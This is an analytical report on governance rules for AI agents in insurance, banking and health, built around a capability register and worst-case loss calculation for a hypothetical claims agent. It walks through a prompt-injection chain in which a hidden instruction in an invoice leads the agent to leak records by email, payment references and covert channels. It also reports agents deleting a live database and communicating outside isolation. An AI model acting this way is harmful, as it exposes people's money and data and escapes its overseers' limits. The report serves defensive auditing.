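Singapore's most detailed document on agents is a governance framework from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the digital sector. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the official announcement, describes the framework as guidance for organisations, so following it is voluntary.

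IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent's *action-space* as the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, and its *autonomy* as the degree to which it decides how to act. The action-space is close to what a capability review lists, but narrower than reach because it leaves out indirect effects.

IMDA divides risk assessment factors into impact and likelihood. Impact factors include access to sensitive data, the ability to change records, and whether those changes are reversible. Likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted material. A reviewer who assumes that the agent is already compromised can use the impact factors unchanged and use the likelihood factors to help decide which agent to review first.

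The framework also recommends that a central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions. Each identity should belong to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have. IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary software over instructions in a prompt. Its advice on the agent platform OpenClaw includes testing the restrictions before launch by attempting forbidden actions.

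Human approval is harder to arrange. IMDA suggests it for irreversible actions, such as sending messages and making payments. At 300 payments an hour, a clerk approving all the claims agent's payments would have 12 seconds for each. IMDA also describes having people approve only payments above a set amount, though the insurer would still need a cap on the total amount paid.

Organisations can check that approvers stay alert by measuring how often approvers reject an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that the clerk approves everything, but it may also mean that the agent rarely errs. The insurer could tell the two apart by adding some plainly wrong requests to the queue and counting how many the clerk rejects.

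Some companies that contributed case studies apply these ideas to single actions. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT support ticket on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be and how feasible human oversight was. Its agent handles the 60% of tickets in the lowest tier without an engineer. Engineers approve its proposals for the next 30%, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

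The lowest tier includes password resets and access requests, which Dayos classes as fully reversible. A capability review would probably put them in a higher tier. If an attacker obtains a new password, the company can cancel it an hour later but can't undo what the attacker read in between. As a safeguard, the agent asks the user to confirm the proposed action, but an attacker using the agent would confirm it.

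A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, has tighter limits. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that states which employees' records the agent may use and the most money it may transfer. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, only reference codes. This description comes from the company itself and includes no attack tests, but the design limits in advance how much money and data could be lost.

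The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks and insurers, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that the guidelines set supervisory expectations for all financial institutions and cover all forms of AI, which include agents according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight, inventories and risk assessment from 7 October 2027, and those on controls such as testing and monitoring a year later.

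According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), the inventory should record approved modes of use, training data and the people accountable. Under the November 2025 draft, the inventory was to include details such as purpose, dependencies, risk rating and validation status, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. Most of these fields describe the system and its paperwork. "Approved modes of use" comes closest to a list of capabilities, but what an organisation approves can be much narrower than what the agent can do. For example, the claims agent is approved to pay valid claims, but it can also send other people's payouts to a thief.

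MAS accepts basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, for AI whose poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm. The Straits Times gives drafting emails and summarising internal meetings as examples. This test works for a tool that processes only the text a user gives it, but less well for one that can search an employee's mailbox, because the EchoLeak vulnerability could have exposed confidential files through an assistant that was otherwise working normally. An institution would have to consider misuse as well as poor performance before deciding that basic policies are enough for such an assistant.

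MAS intends to consult in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. In the meantime, it has published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework developed with industry that applies to individual actions. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* explains that SAFR covers how an institution authorises an agent's actions, when a person becomes involved and what to record at each decision. Each action is assessed before it runs, as in the experimental systems that check each tool call. However, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

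The head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, has gone further in speeches, saying that institutions "must be able to ensure" that agents stay within users' instructions, institutional policies and risk limits (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). His remarks suggest what the consultation may cover, but they are not rules.

MAS is also working on agents that belong to customers. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* describes a planned "Know Your Agent" protocol that a bank could use to establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding what the agent may do. Chia advised customers not to give personal agents their logins. If the protocol works, the bank could allow an agent to pay one electricity bill without letting it do everything the customer can.

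### Rules in the EU, the UK and the United States

If the insurer with the claims agent were in the European Union, it would be subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding law that has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms there since January 2025. DORA covers all their information technology, including agents, but has no separate rules for agents.

DORA's best-known list is the register of information, in which a firm records its contracts with outside technology suppliers. If the insurer rents the claims agent's model from a supplier, the register must include that contract, but not the agent's €2,000 payment limit or its access to 400,000 records. Other parts of DORA are more relevant to what the agent can do. Firms must document their information assets and the systems that support each business function, and the detailed rules require access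 rights based on least privilege and restrict shared accounts. Under those rules, an insurer would find it hard to justify giving an agent a general-purpose login to the whole policy database.

DORA also requires firms to test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, usually every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access they failed to obtain. Giving testers control of the claims agent at the start would let them directly examine what it can reach.

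The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for high-risk systems. These systems must record events automatically, and their design must let a person monitor, override and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

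That list includes assessing creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, but not handling private insurance claims. The claims agent therefore probably falls outside the high-risk category, even though it can pay out €600,000 an hour. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose and whom their decisions affect, so an agent's permissions have little influence on its classification.

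UK regulators have relied on existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI. Its operational resilience rules, and parallel ones from the Prudential Regulation Authority, require banks and insurers to identify their important business services, map the people and systems behind them, and keep disruption within a maximum tolerable level. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to keep an inventory of their models if they use internal models to calculate capital. A firm could include an agent in the map or the inventory without recording what the agent's credentials allow it to do.

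FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user intended, and that their multi-step decisions can be hard to audit. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict agents' actions. The report creates no new duties, but brokers' existing duties to supervise their business and keep records apply whatever technology they use.

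In early 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards are voluntary for most companies, asked for information on the security of AI agents. It also published a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and receive authority. Both documents cover questions that a capability review has to answer, but neither is a requirement.

In April 2026, the US federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss from faulty or misused models. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. A US bank can still use the guidance's methods for an agent, but it can't assume that an agent that passes them has met an official standard for agents.

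### Health records

A US health insurer or hospital with a similar agent would be legally required to comply with the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule, which long predates AI agents, requires an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information. In practice, the organisation locates this information, identifies threats and weaknesses, examines its current safeguards, and estimates likelihood and impact.

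That analysis has to include the claims agent, because the agent can read medical records. But the rule does not specify a method, so an analyst could write "prompt injection, low likelihood, high impact" without working out how many records a compromised agent could send out in an hour.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires systems that hold health information to admit only people *or software programs* with access rights, so the organisation has to decide what access the agent should have. The systems must also record activity so that somebody can examine it. The Privacy Rule adds that organisations should generally use no more information than a task needs, with an exception for treatment. For a claims agent, a natural way to comply is to use a harness that opens only the record for the current claim. A hospital agent that helps a doctor treat patients falls under the exception, so its access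 limits depend more on the hospital's own judgement.

In January 2025 the US health department proposed requiring a written inventory of technology and a map of how health information moves through it. The map would help a reviewer find indirect routes, such as notes that the claims agent writes and another program reads.

### The requirements compared

| Text | Legal force | What to list | Permissions and human approval | Failure scenarios | Records |
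|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies | Advice | Agents, their identities and roles | Least privilege; approval for high-impact actions | Examples that begin with a compromise; threat modelling | Actions, tool use and changes of privilege |
| APRA's letter | Supervisory expectation | AI tools and uses | Privileged access; people in high-risk decisions | Supplier failure; fallback for critical operations | Continuous monitoring in proportion to the use |
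| IMDA's framework | Voluntary guidance | Agents' identities and permissions | Limits in software; approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Impact and likelihood; threat modelling | Actions and the capacity in which the agent acts |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectation, in phases from October 2027 | AI uses, systems and models | Controls and human oversight in proportion to risk | Consequences of poor performance | Inventory, with accountable people |
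| SAFR | Industry framework, with no supervisory force | What each agent may do | A check before each action; rules for involving people | Outcomes that differ from intent | Each decision |
| DORA | EU law | Technology assets and supplier contracts | Least privilege | Severe disruption; simulated attacks for selected firms | System events and changes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | EU law, with main duties postponed to December 2027 | Documentation for each system | A person able to override and stop the system | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Automatic event logs |
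| UK operational resilience rules | Binding rules and supervisory expectations | Important services and what they depend on | Nothing specific to agents | Severe but plausible disruption | Written self-assessment |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Advice on existing duties | No separate list | Suggested limits and human involvement | Agents that exceed their authority | Suggested tracking of actions |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US law | Health information and the risks to it | Access only for authorised people and programs | Threats, with likelihood and impact | System activity |

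### "Severe but plausible" and the worst case

Under the UK's operational resilience rules, firms test whether they could keep important services within tolerable limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The same phrase appears in the detailed rules under DORA and in Australia's standard on operational risk. As in a worst-case review, the firm assumes the disruption has already happened and examines the consequences, so a low probability of failure is no reason to skip the test.

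They measure different consequences, however. Suppose the company that supplies the claims agent's model is offline for three days. At 5,000 messages a day, 15,000 would pile up, which is 150 days of work for a clerk who can deal with 100 a day. A resilience test is designed to find this problem. Now suppose an attacker controls the agent for a 60-hour weekend. The service keeps running and claimants get their answers on time, but up to €36 million goes to the attacker. A firm that defined its limit as two days without claims payments would still pass the test.

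Resilience tests can cover some of this. The UK rules include data corruption and manipulation among the circumstances to consider, and an insurer could add altered bank details to a scenario. It would then have to measure money and records lost as well as hours of interruption.

The word "plausible" marks a more basic difference. It keeps firms from preparing for absurd scenarios, but someone has to decide which scenarios are absurd, a judgement that a capability reviewer doesn't have to make. Before July 2026, few people would have called the agents' attack on Hugging Face plausible.

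Resilience tests also differ in scope. They concentrate on important services, but the PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database. An insurer that reviewed only the agents behind important services could overlook a minor agent with a forgotten credential.

Resilience tests also show whether the insurer can manage without the agent, which a worst-case review can miss. If switching off the claims agent is the only way to stop an attack, and nobody else can process claims, managers may hesitate while losses grow. APRA's demand for credible fallback processes therefore makes a worst-case limit easier to enforce.

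### From a list of uses to a list of actions

APRA and MAS ask for inventories of AI uses, and DORA's register covers contracts. For these records, the insurer could enter "claims agent; processes health claims; owner: head of claims" and add the supplier's name. The entry wouldn't show whether the payment service had a daily cap, but it would still be useful because reviewers need to know that an agent exists before they can review it.

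The six agencies and IMDA ask organisations to link each agent's identity to its roles or permissions. An organisation that does this can discover that the claims agent can both change bank details and approve payments. It may not discover that the claims agent can influence the treasury agent through its notes, because no permission records that influence.

SAFR and the approval rules from the six agencies and IMDA cover individual actions, but none of them is binding. Binding rules cover individual actions mostly through general security duties. HIPAA requires organisations to control which programs can access health information and to record activity in the systems that contain it. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events, but the claims agent may not count as high-risk.

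These requirements cover changes to an agent unevenly. Suppose the insurer raises the claims agent's daily cap from €100,000 to €1 million. The possible loss over a 60-hour weekend rises from €400,000 to €4 million. The agent's purpose, owner and supplier stay the same, so neither its entry in an inventory of uses nor the contract in DORA's register changes. But DORA also requires firms to record, test and approve changes to their systems and security settings, so the new cap should appear in the insurer's change records. A reviewer would find it there only if they knew which setting to look for.

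## What a capability register should contain, with a worked example

A capability register would show the claims agent's daily cap next to the system that enforces it, the person who approved it and the loss it still allows. Several organisations have published formats for describing agents, each covering part of this. The most complete is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP) in *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini.

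### The World Economic Forum's profile

An ACAP is an organisation's written authorisation for one agent to act in one workflow. An insurer that used the same agent for claims and complaints would write two. Each ACAP has seven sections.

| Section | Contents | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, limits of the job, named owner | Settles health claims but not complaints |
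| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, classes of data, countries | Claims inbox, policy database, payment service |
| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do, and which actions have serious effects | Approving payments |
| D. Controls and enforcement | How the organisation enforces each limit | A program that refuses payments over €2,000 |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and the evidence needed before the agent gets more authority | Results of attempts to exceed the limit |
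| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does in use, what went wrong, what changed | A new version of the model |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent, and when they must do so again | Head of claims, every year |

In section C, the organisation classifies actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited. The insurer might permit the claims agent to look up a policy, require a clerk's approval for payments over €2,000, and prohibit the agent from cancelling policies.

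Section C also includes a register of consequential events, those with significant legal, financial, security, safety or similar effects. For each one, the organisation records the action, why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, the check that must come first, the approver and the route for escalating problems. A change of bank details, for example, matters because it could redirect a policyholder's money, and the check might be a phone call to the policyholder. The Forum also accepts fixed rules in software as checks, which helps when there are too many actions for people to review.

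Each section has a completion test. Section C is complete only when every consequential event has a check and an approver. For section D, designers must name a technical enforcement point for every limit in section C, and no critical limit may depend solely on an AI system's oversight. Before launch, engineers must also show that they can pause the agent and revoke its access, and that the controls work. Replit's code freeze would have failed section D's test because it existed only as an instruction to the model.

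The launch test is too weak because it only requires that nobody can bypass the controls "in normal operation". A compromised agent is not operating normally, so the insurer should test the controls with an attacker choosing the agent's calls.

The profile also lacks a worst-case figure. The Forum asks for a risk tier and a list of ways the agent could fail or be misused, but not for the amount of money or number of records at stake. It suggests spending caps mainly to control the cost of running the agent, such as the cost of repeated calls to an expensive model. The Forum drew on workshops and interviews with practitioners, but it presents no results from organisations that have used the finished profile.

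### What other descriptions of agents leave out

The ACAP builds on a technical description of the agent, often an *agent card*, a term used for more than one kind of document. The World Economic Forum (2025) used it for a kind of CV that describes an agent before an organisation adopts it. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which agents use to find and contact one another, an agent card is a short file for other programs to read.

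According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the protocol's card contains the agent's name, description, provider, version, web addresses and skills. It also specifies how callers must identify themselves to the agent, but has no field for the agent's own access to other systems. The card could therefore describe the claims agent as "settles health insurance claims" and omit its access to 400,000 records. A digital signature would show who signed the card and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the description was complete.

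The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool definition has a name, a description and a schema for the tool's inputs. The schema could limit a payment to €2,000, but it can't limit the daily total because it applies to each call separately. The definition also has no standard field for the credentials the tool uses or the person who approves its actions.

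Developers can add hints about whether a tool only reads data, destroys anything, is safe to call repeatedly, or deals with the outside world. Even honest hints can mislead. A developer could reasonably mark a payment tool as non-destructive because it adds a transaction and deletes nothing, and could accurately mark a tool as read-only even if it can read every policyholder's medical history. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns that untrustworthy suppliers can lie in the hints, that the hints enforce nothing, and that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are in the session.

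A software bill of materials lists a program's components. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, includes each component's name, version, producer and licence. If somebody discovered a flaw in one version of the program that reads invoices, the insurer could use the list to check quickly whether its claims agent used that version.

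In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published additional elements for AI systems, including models, datasets, data flows and security controls. The group considered adding the system's level of autonomy, which it thought could help assess the impact of a compromise. It decided against a separate element, noting that countries may address autonomy differently.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a bill of materials for what an agent is allowed to do, covering tools, permissions, memory, credentials, approvals, logs and links to other agents. Dutta and Moharir compared it with three existing kinds of bill of materials on 16 features. It covered the equivalent of 14, while none of the others covered more than two. The researchers chose the features themselves, and most describe things their format was designed to record, so the scores are weak evidence of its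 quality. The comparison is more useful as a list of what ordinary bills of materials omit.

Dutta and Moharir also made 33 random changes to the descriptions of 13 open-source agents, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. A program that compared the old and new descriptions found all 33 and classified them correctly. This is unsurprising, because every change was to a field in the format. It shows that changes in an agent's authority are easy to detect once somebody has recorded them, and they acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

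Two other proposals, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), list permissions for each tool server or add-on skill. A reviewer would still have to notice when two harmless-looking permissions are dangerous together.

### The fields and the reasons for them

The register below combines these formats with lessons from the theory and the incidents. In the last column, "ACAP" and "bill of materials" mean that the published format includes the field. "Inferred" means that none of the formats above includes it in this form. All of the formats are voluntary.

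| Field | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Somebody has to answer for the agent, and a reviewer can't identify excessive access without knowing the job | ACAP |
| Model and shared components | One flaw can affect every agent that shares a component, and a new model may find new routes | ACAP; AI bill of materials |
| Actions, by verb, type of data and volume | "Reads up to 400,000 medical records" is more informative than "uses the policy database" | ACAP; volume inferred |
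| Credentials and their lifetime | A thief can use a credential without the agent | ACAP; agent bill of materials |
| Who can write to the agent's inputs | These people can attempt an injection | Agent bill of materials, in part; naming the people inferred |
| Outgoing channels | Data can leave through routes that nobody thinks of as tools | ACAP for external communication; other routes inferred |
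| Agents it can influence | Their actions may become part of its reach | Agent bill of materials for direct links and shared memory; influence through business records inferred |
| Value and rate limits, with enforcement points | A limit only in the instructions doesn't bind a compromised agent | ACAP for enforcement points; limits on total payouts inferred |
| Reversibility | Irreversible actions need a check beforehand | ACAP |
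| Approver | An auditor has to know whose approval to look for | ACAP |
| Worst-case action, with a figure | Managers need to compare the loss with what the organisation can bear | Inferred |
| Test evidence | A setting may not work as its label suggests | ACAP |
| Logs | Investigators need records that the agent can't alter | ACAP; agent bill of materials |
| Triggers for re-approval | The agent can change while its purpose stays the same | ACAP |
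| How to stop it | Staff under pressure need to know which access to revoke and who takes over the work | ACAP |

The list of actions should include those that don't look like tool use, such as the claims agent refusing claims and writing notes, because both can cause harm. Each action needs its own verb, because "manages policies" could mean reading an address or redirecting a payout.

For each credential, the reviewer should record what someone holding it could do directly, without going through the agent or its harness. The theft of Drift's tokens showed that a thief can use credentials this way. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can work out an agent's permissions for each task, because the task arrives as text that a program can read. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable its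 model is.

An expiry date matters because permission can outlast the reason for granting it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found mechanisms for granting and checking an agent's permissions but almost none for withdrawing them, letting them expire, or checking whether an action was still authorised when it took place. The insurer could set each credential to stop working on a given date unless its owner renews it.

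Some entries will be unknown, especially for an agent rented from a supplier. Dutta and Moharir allow "unknown" as an answer, which is better than a guess. In the worst-case calculation, the reviewer should treat an unknown limit as no limit until someone tests it.

The worst-case field should show the calculation as well as the result, including the assumed time before the attacker is detected. Another reviewer can then redo the calculation when a cap changes or the insurer improves its monitoring.

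### The register for the claims agent

The insurer plans four changes. The payment service will pay out no more than €50,000 a day for the claims agent and the treasury agent together. It will wait 24 hours before sending money to a newly changed bank account. The policy database will open only the record for the claim being handled, for at most 1,000 claims a day. The mail server will send the agent's emails only to policyholders and clinics whose addresses are already on file.

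These limits have to leave room for ordinary work. Suppose the agent settles about 700 claims on a normal day and pays out €35,000. The daily cap then leaves a margin of €15,000, and clerks handle any claims that would exceed it.

| Field | Now | After the four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Head of claims; settles health claims | Same |
| Model and shared components | A supplier's hosted model; notes shared with the treasury agent | Same |
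| Actions | Reads 400,000 medical and financial records; changes bank details; approves and refuses claims; writes notes; sends email | Reads one record per claim, at most 1,000 a day; other actions unchanged |
| Credentials | A database login and a payment token, neither with an expiry date | Database access ends with each claim; payment token still has no expiry date |
| Who can write to its inputs | Anyone who can send an email | Same |
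| Outgoing channels | Email to anyone; payment references; notes | Email to addresses on file; payment references; notes |
| Agents it can influence | Treasury agent, through the notes | Same |
| Limits and enforcement points | €2,000 a payment and 300 payments an hour, in the harness | Also €50,000 a day and a 24-hour hold, in the payment service; record limit, in the database; address check, in the mail server |
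| Reversibility | Payments rarely, disclosures never | Same, but staff have 24 hours to cancel a change of account |
| Approver | None up to €2,000; a clerk above that | Same |
| Worst case | €600,000 an hour; 400,000 records | €50,000 a day; 1,000 records a day |
| Test evidence | None | Dated results of attempts to exceed each limit |
| Logs | Agent's notes and payment service's records | Also database and mail server records, which the agent can't edit |
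| Triggers for re-approval | None | A new model, tool, credential or limit; an incident; 12 months since the last approval |
| How to stop it | Switch off the harness | Revoke the agent's access at each service; clerks take over urgent claims |

The improved register lists two unresolved problems. The payment token needs an expiry date, and the treasury agent still reads notes that a stranger's email may have influenced. Now that both are listed, the insurer can assign them to someone.

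### The worst case, before and after

Before the changes, a compromised claims agent can pay out

300 payments × €2,000 = €600,000 an hour

If nobody notices for six hours, the loss is €3.6 million. The agent can also read all 400,000 records and email them to anyone. The payment loss may be higher, because the €2,000 and hourly limits are in the harness and a thief who stole the payment token could bypass both. The estimate also excludes money that the treasury agent might move because of a false note.

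After the changes, the most that can leave is

loss ≤ the smaller of (€600,000 × *t*) and (€50,000 × *d*)

where *t* is the number of hours until somebody stops the agent and *d* is the number of calendar days those hours touch. Six hours within one day give a maximum loss of €50,000, or a seventy-second of the old figure. If the six hours include midnight, the maximum is €100,000. Over a 60-hour weekend that touches four calendar days, it is €200,000. The insurer could instead apply the cap to any period of 24 hours, which would reduce the weekend figure to €150,000 and the six-hour figure to €50,000 at any time of day. The register should therefore state which kind of "day" the payment service uses.

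These limits hold even if a thief uses the payment token directly, because the payment service enforces the cap. They also cover payments that the treasury agent might make in response to a false note, since both agents share an allowance.

The daily cap makes a fast alarm less useful for protecting money. At 300 payments an hour, an attacker can reach the cap in five minutes by approving 25 payments of €2,000. An alarm after ten minutes comes too late to prevent any of that loss. If the insurer added a limit of €5,000 an hour, the same alarm would usually hold the loss to €5,000, and normal payments could continue if they were spread fairly evenly over a ten-hour day.

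The 24-hour hold does not reduce the maximum loss, because an attacker who already has a policy can submit false claims and receive the whole €50,000 in their own account. It does protect other policyholders from having their payouts redirected, provided someone checks the change in time. The insurer should notify the policyholder of the change at an address or phone number that the agent can't change. A hold measured in working days would be safer, because an attacker who changes an account on Friday evening can use it on Saturday evening.

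The table shows the changes applied one at a time for a six-hour compromise within a single day. In this scenario, the attacker is a policyholder and controls the agent throughout, including while it handles other people's claims.

| Limits in force | Most money lost | Records the agent can read | Full records the attacker can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | €3.6 million | 400,000 | 400,000 |
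| Add the €50,000 daily cap | €50,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Add the 24-hour hold | €50,000, none of it to newly changed accounts | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Read only the claim in hand | €50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Email only addresses on file | €50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Use fixed templates for emails and payment references | €50,000 | 1,000 | None through these channels |

The restriction on email addresses would stop an outsider from receiving records by email, but it makes no difference to an attacker who is a policyholder. The attack could go like this:

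1. The attacker submits a claim with an instruction hidden in the invoice.
2. The agent copies the instruction into its notes and reads it again when it handles later claims.
3. Each time the agent opens another policyholder's record, it emails the contents to the attacker.
4. The mail server finds the attacker's address on file and sends the email.

The insurer could require each email to go to the policyholder whose claim is open. But the agent could still save other people's data in its notes and send it to the attacker when the attacker's own claim was open. As long as the agent can write free text, the mail server can't easily distinguish a stolen diagnosis from an ordinary explanation.

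With fixed templates, the agent chooses a message such as "claim approved" or "please send a receipt". Ordinary software fills in the claim number and amount from the open claim and sends the message to that claim's policyholder. The agent can't type anything or choose another recipient. A clerk writes the few messages that no template fits.

Payment references need the same treatment. The reference on a bank transfer appears on the recipient's statement, so the agent could send the attacker 300 tiny payments an hour, each with a few words from somebody's medical history. A reviewer who listed only the agent's email tool would have missed this route. The insurer can prevent this by having the payment service use the claim number as the reference.

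The agent can still leak a small amount of information. If it has eight templates, its choice of template can encode one of eight values, or three bits. The payment amount can carry more, because there are 200,000 possible amounts from €0.01 to €2,000, enough to encode a short diagnosis code. Denning's model leaves out covert channels like these. The insurer could narrow the payment channel by having software calculate the amount from a price list. The register should therefore describe the remaining disclosure as "no full records" rather than zero.

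### Checking the register against the live system

The register records what the insurer believes about the agent, and an auditor has to check whether it is true. The auditor should first get a list of the agent's access rights from every system that accepts its credentials. These lists should come from the people who run the database, payment service and mail server, because the team that runs the agent may have copied its list from the register.

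The auditor then compares the lists in both directions. A right that exists in the payment service but not in the register is undeclared access. An entry in the register with no matching right may be out of date, or the agent may have that access through a credential nobody has recorded. For tools connected through MCP, the auditor has to request the tool list with the agent's own credentials. The specification allows a server to show different tools to callers with different rights, so an administrator's list may not match the agent's.

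The auditor also has to search for stray credentials like the PocketOS token. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit of nine virtual machines running agents in healthcare. The audit found four high-severity problems, and the fixes included removing credentials from start-up files and tightening access to other files. The AI agent that carried out the audit had broad access to the machines but could not change the log of its own actions. An insurer that automates its checks should add the auditing agent to the register too, because that agent would be a valuable target.

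The auditor checks whether the limits work by making test calls on a copy of the system, which has dummy accounts and the same settings as the live one.

| Entry in the register | Test call | Result if the entry is correct |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic payment over €2,000 | Pay €2,000.01 without a clerk's approval | Harness refuses |
| €50,000 a day for both agents | Pay €30,000 through the claims agent, then the same through the treasury agent | Payment service stops at €50,000 |
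| 24-hour hold | Change an account, then pay into it after 23 hours | Payment service holds the money |
| One record per claim | Open a record that has no open claim | Database refuses |
| 1,000 records a day | Open record number 1,001 | Database refuses |
| Email only to addresses on file | Write to a new address | Mail server refuses |
| Revoking access stops the agent | Revoke the payment token, then repeat a payment that worked | Payment service refuses |

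The auditor should send these calls directly to the tools instead of prompting the agent to make them. A well-trained model might refuse to pay €2,000.01 even if no software enforced the limit, and the test would appear to succeed. To test limits enforced outside the harness, the auditor should also use the agent's credentials without the harness, as someone who had stolen them would.

Each tool needs a test call because its description may be inaccurate or vague. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studies tools whose code does more than their descriptions claim, or less. A description such as "process local files" is too vague to show whether the tool searches files or deletes them. If the insurer's tool for changing bank details could also change email addresses, an attacker could put a new address on file and get past the check in the mail server. *MCP-SandboxScan*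 (2026) compares the outside connections that tools declare with those they make when run. Such a scan can reveal undeclared connections only if the test triggers them.

Approval settings need testing as well. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, was set to require approval before it created an email draft, yet a logged request indicated that no approval was needed. In another product, Claude Cowork, a warning suggested that starting a new task would end a permission to delete files, but the old task still had that permission when somebody restarted it. These were hands-on trials of particular versions, so they don't show how common such faults are. The paper tests whether revoking a permission worked by repeating the request and checking whether it fails, and an auditor can do the same.

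### Checking what the agent actually did

The auditor can use access rights and test calls to establish what the agent could do on the day of the audit, but needs records to establish what it did in March. The insurer also has to state its claim precisely enough for the auditor to confirm or refute it from those records.

Yue Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists four things to specify before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. An insurer could specify all four by writing "In March, the claims agent paid no money into an account within 24 hours of a change to that account" and naming the version of the hold rule, the payment and account-change records and who writes them, and how the auditor will compare them.

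The auditor can reach three verdicts. One genuine payment after 20 hours contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. The records support the claim only if they cover every payment and each one complied. If the database lost a day of account changes and the auditor found no violation elsewhere, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao shows that support for such claims can depend on a record that the agent doesn't write. If the agent makes a payment and doesn't log it, nobody can detect the omission from the log alone. The auditor therefore matches each payment in the payment service's records to an entry in the agent's log, and each entry to a payment. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered the entries, but not that the agent recorded every action.

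Approvals raise a similar issue. In Zhao's teaching example, which uses invented records, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms the action in the chat window. The policy requires a separate authorisation server to issue an approval naming the recipient and the exact attachment. The server has no such approval, so the email violates the policy even though the agent's log contains a confirmation. The insurer should keep clerks' approvals in the payment service, tied to the account and the amount. The record still can't show whether the clerk understood what they were approving.

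The insurer could automate part of the audit by comparing the live access rights with the register every night. A new permission would then trigger re-approval the next morning rather than at the annual review. But neither the comparison nor the test calls can rule out a route that nobody knows about, like the shared package store through which OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents communicated.

### Harm outside the register

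The claims agent can do serious harm while staying within every limit. Suppose it wrongly refuses 3% of the 700 claims it handles each day. That is 21 people a day, some of whom may delay treatment because they can't afford it. These refusals involve no theft or data leak, and they would reduce the insurer's payouts, so a manager watching only the worst-case figures might think the agent was doing well.

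The register covers part of this problem. Because it lists "refuses claims" as an action, a reviewer can ask what would happen if an attacker made the agent refuse everything. The agent would refuse about 700 claims a day, and the insurer could require a clerk to look at any sudden rise in refusals. An attacker could also delay genuine claims by using up the daily cap.

But the register can't show how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, or whether it refuses some groups of patients more often than others with similar claims. The World Economic Forum asks organisations to consider harms that may occur even when security and access controls work as intended. For the insurer, this means having experienced clerks reassess a random sample of refused claims without seeing the agent's decision, then comparing error rates across treatments and patient groups.
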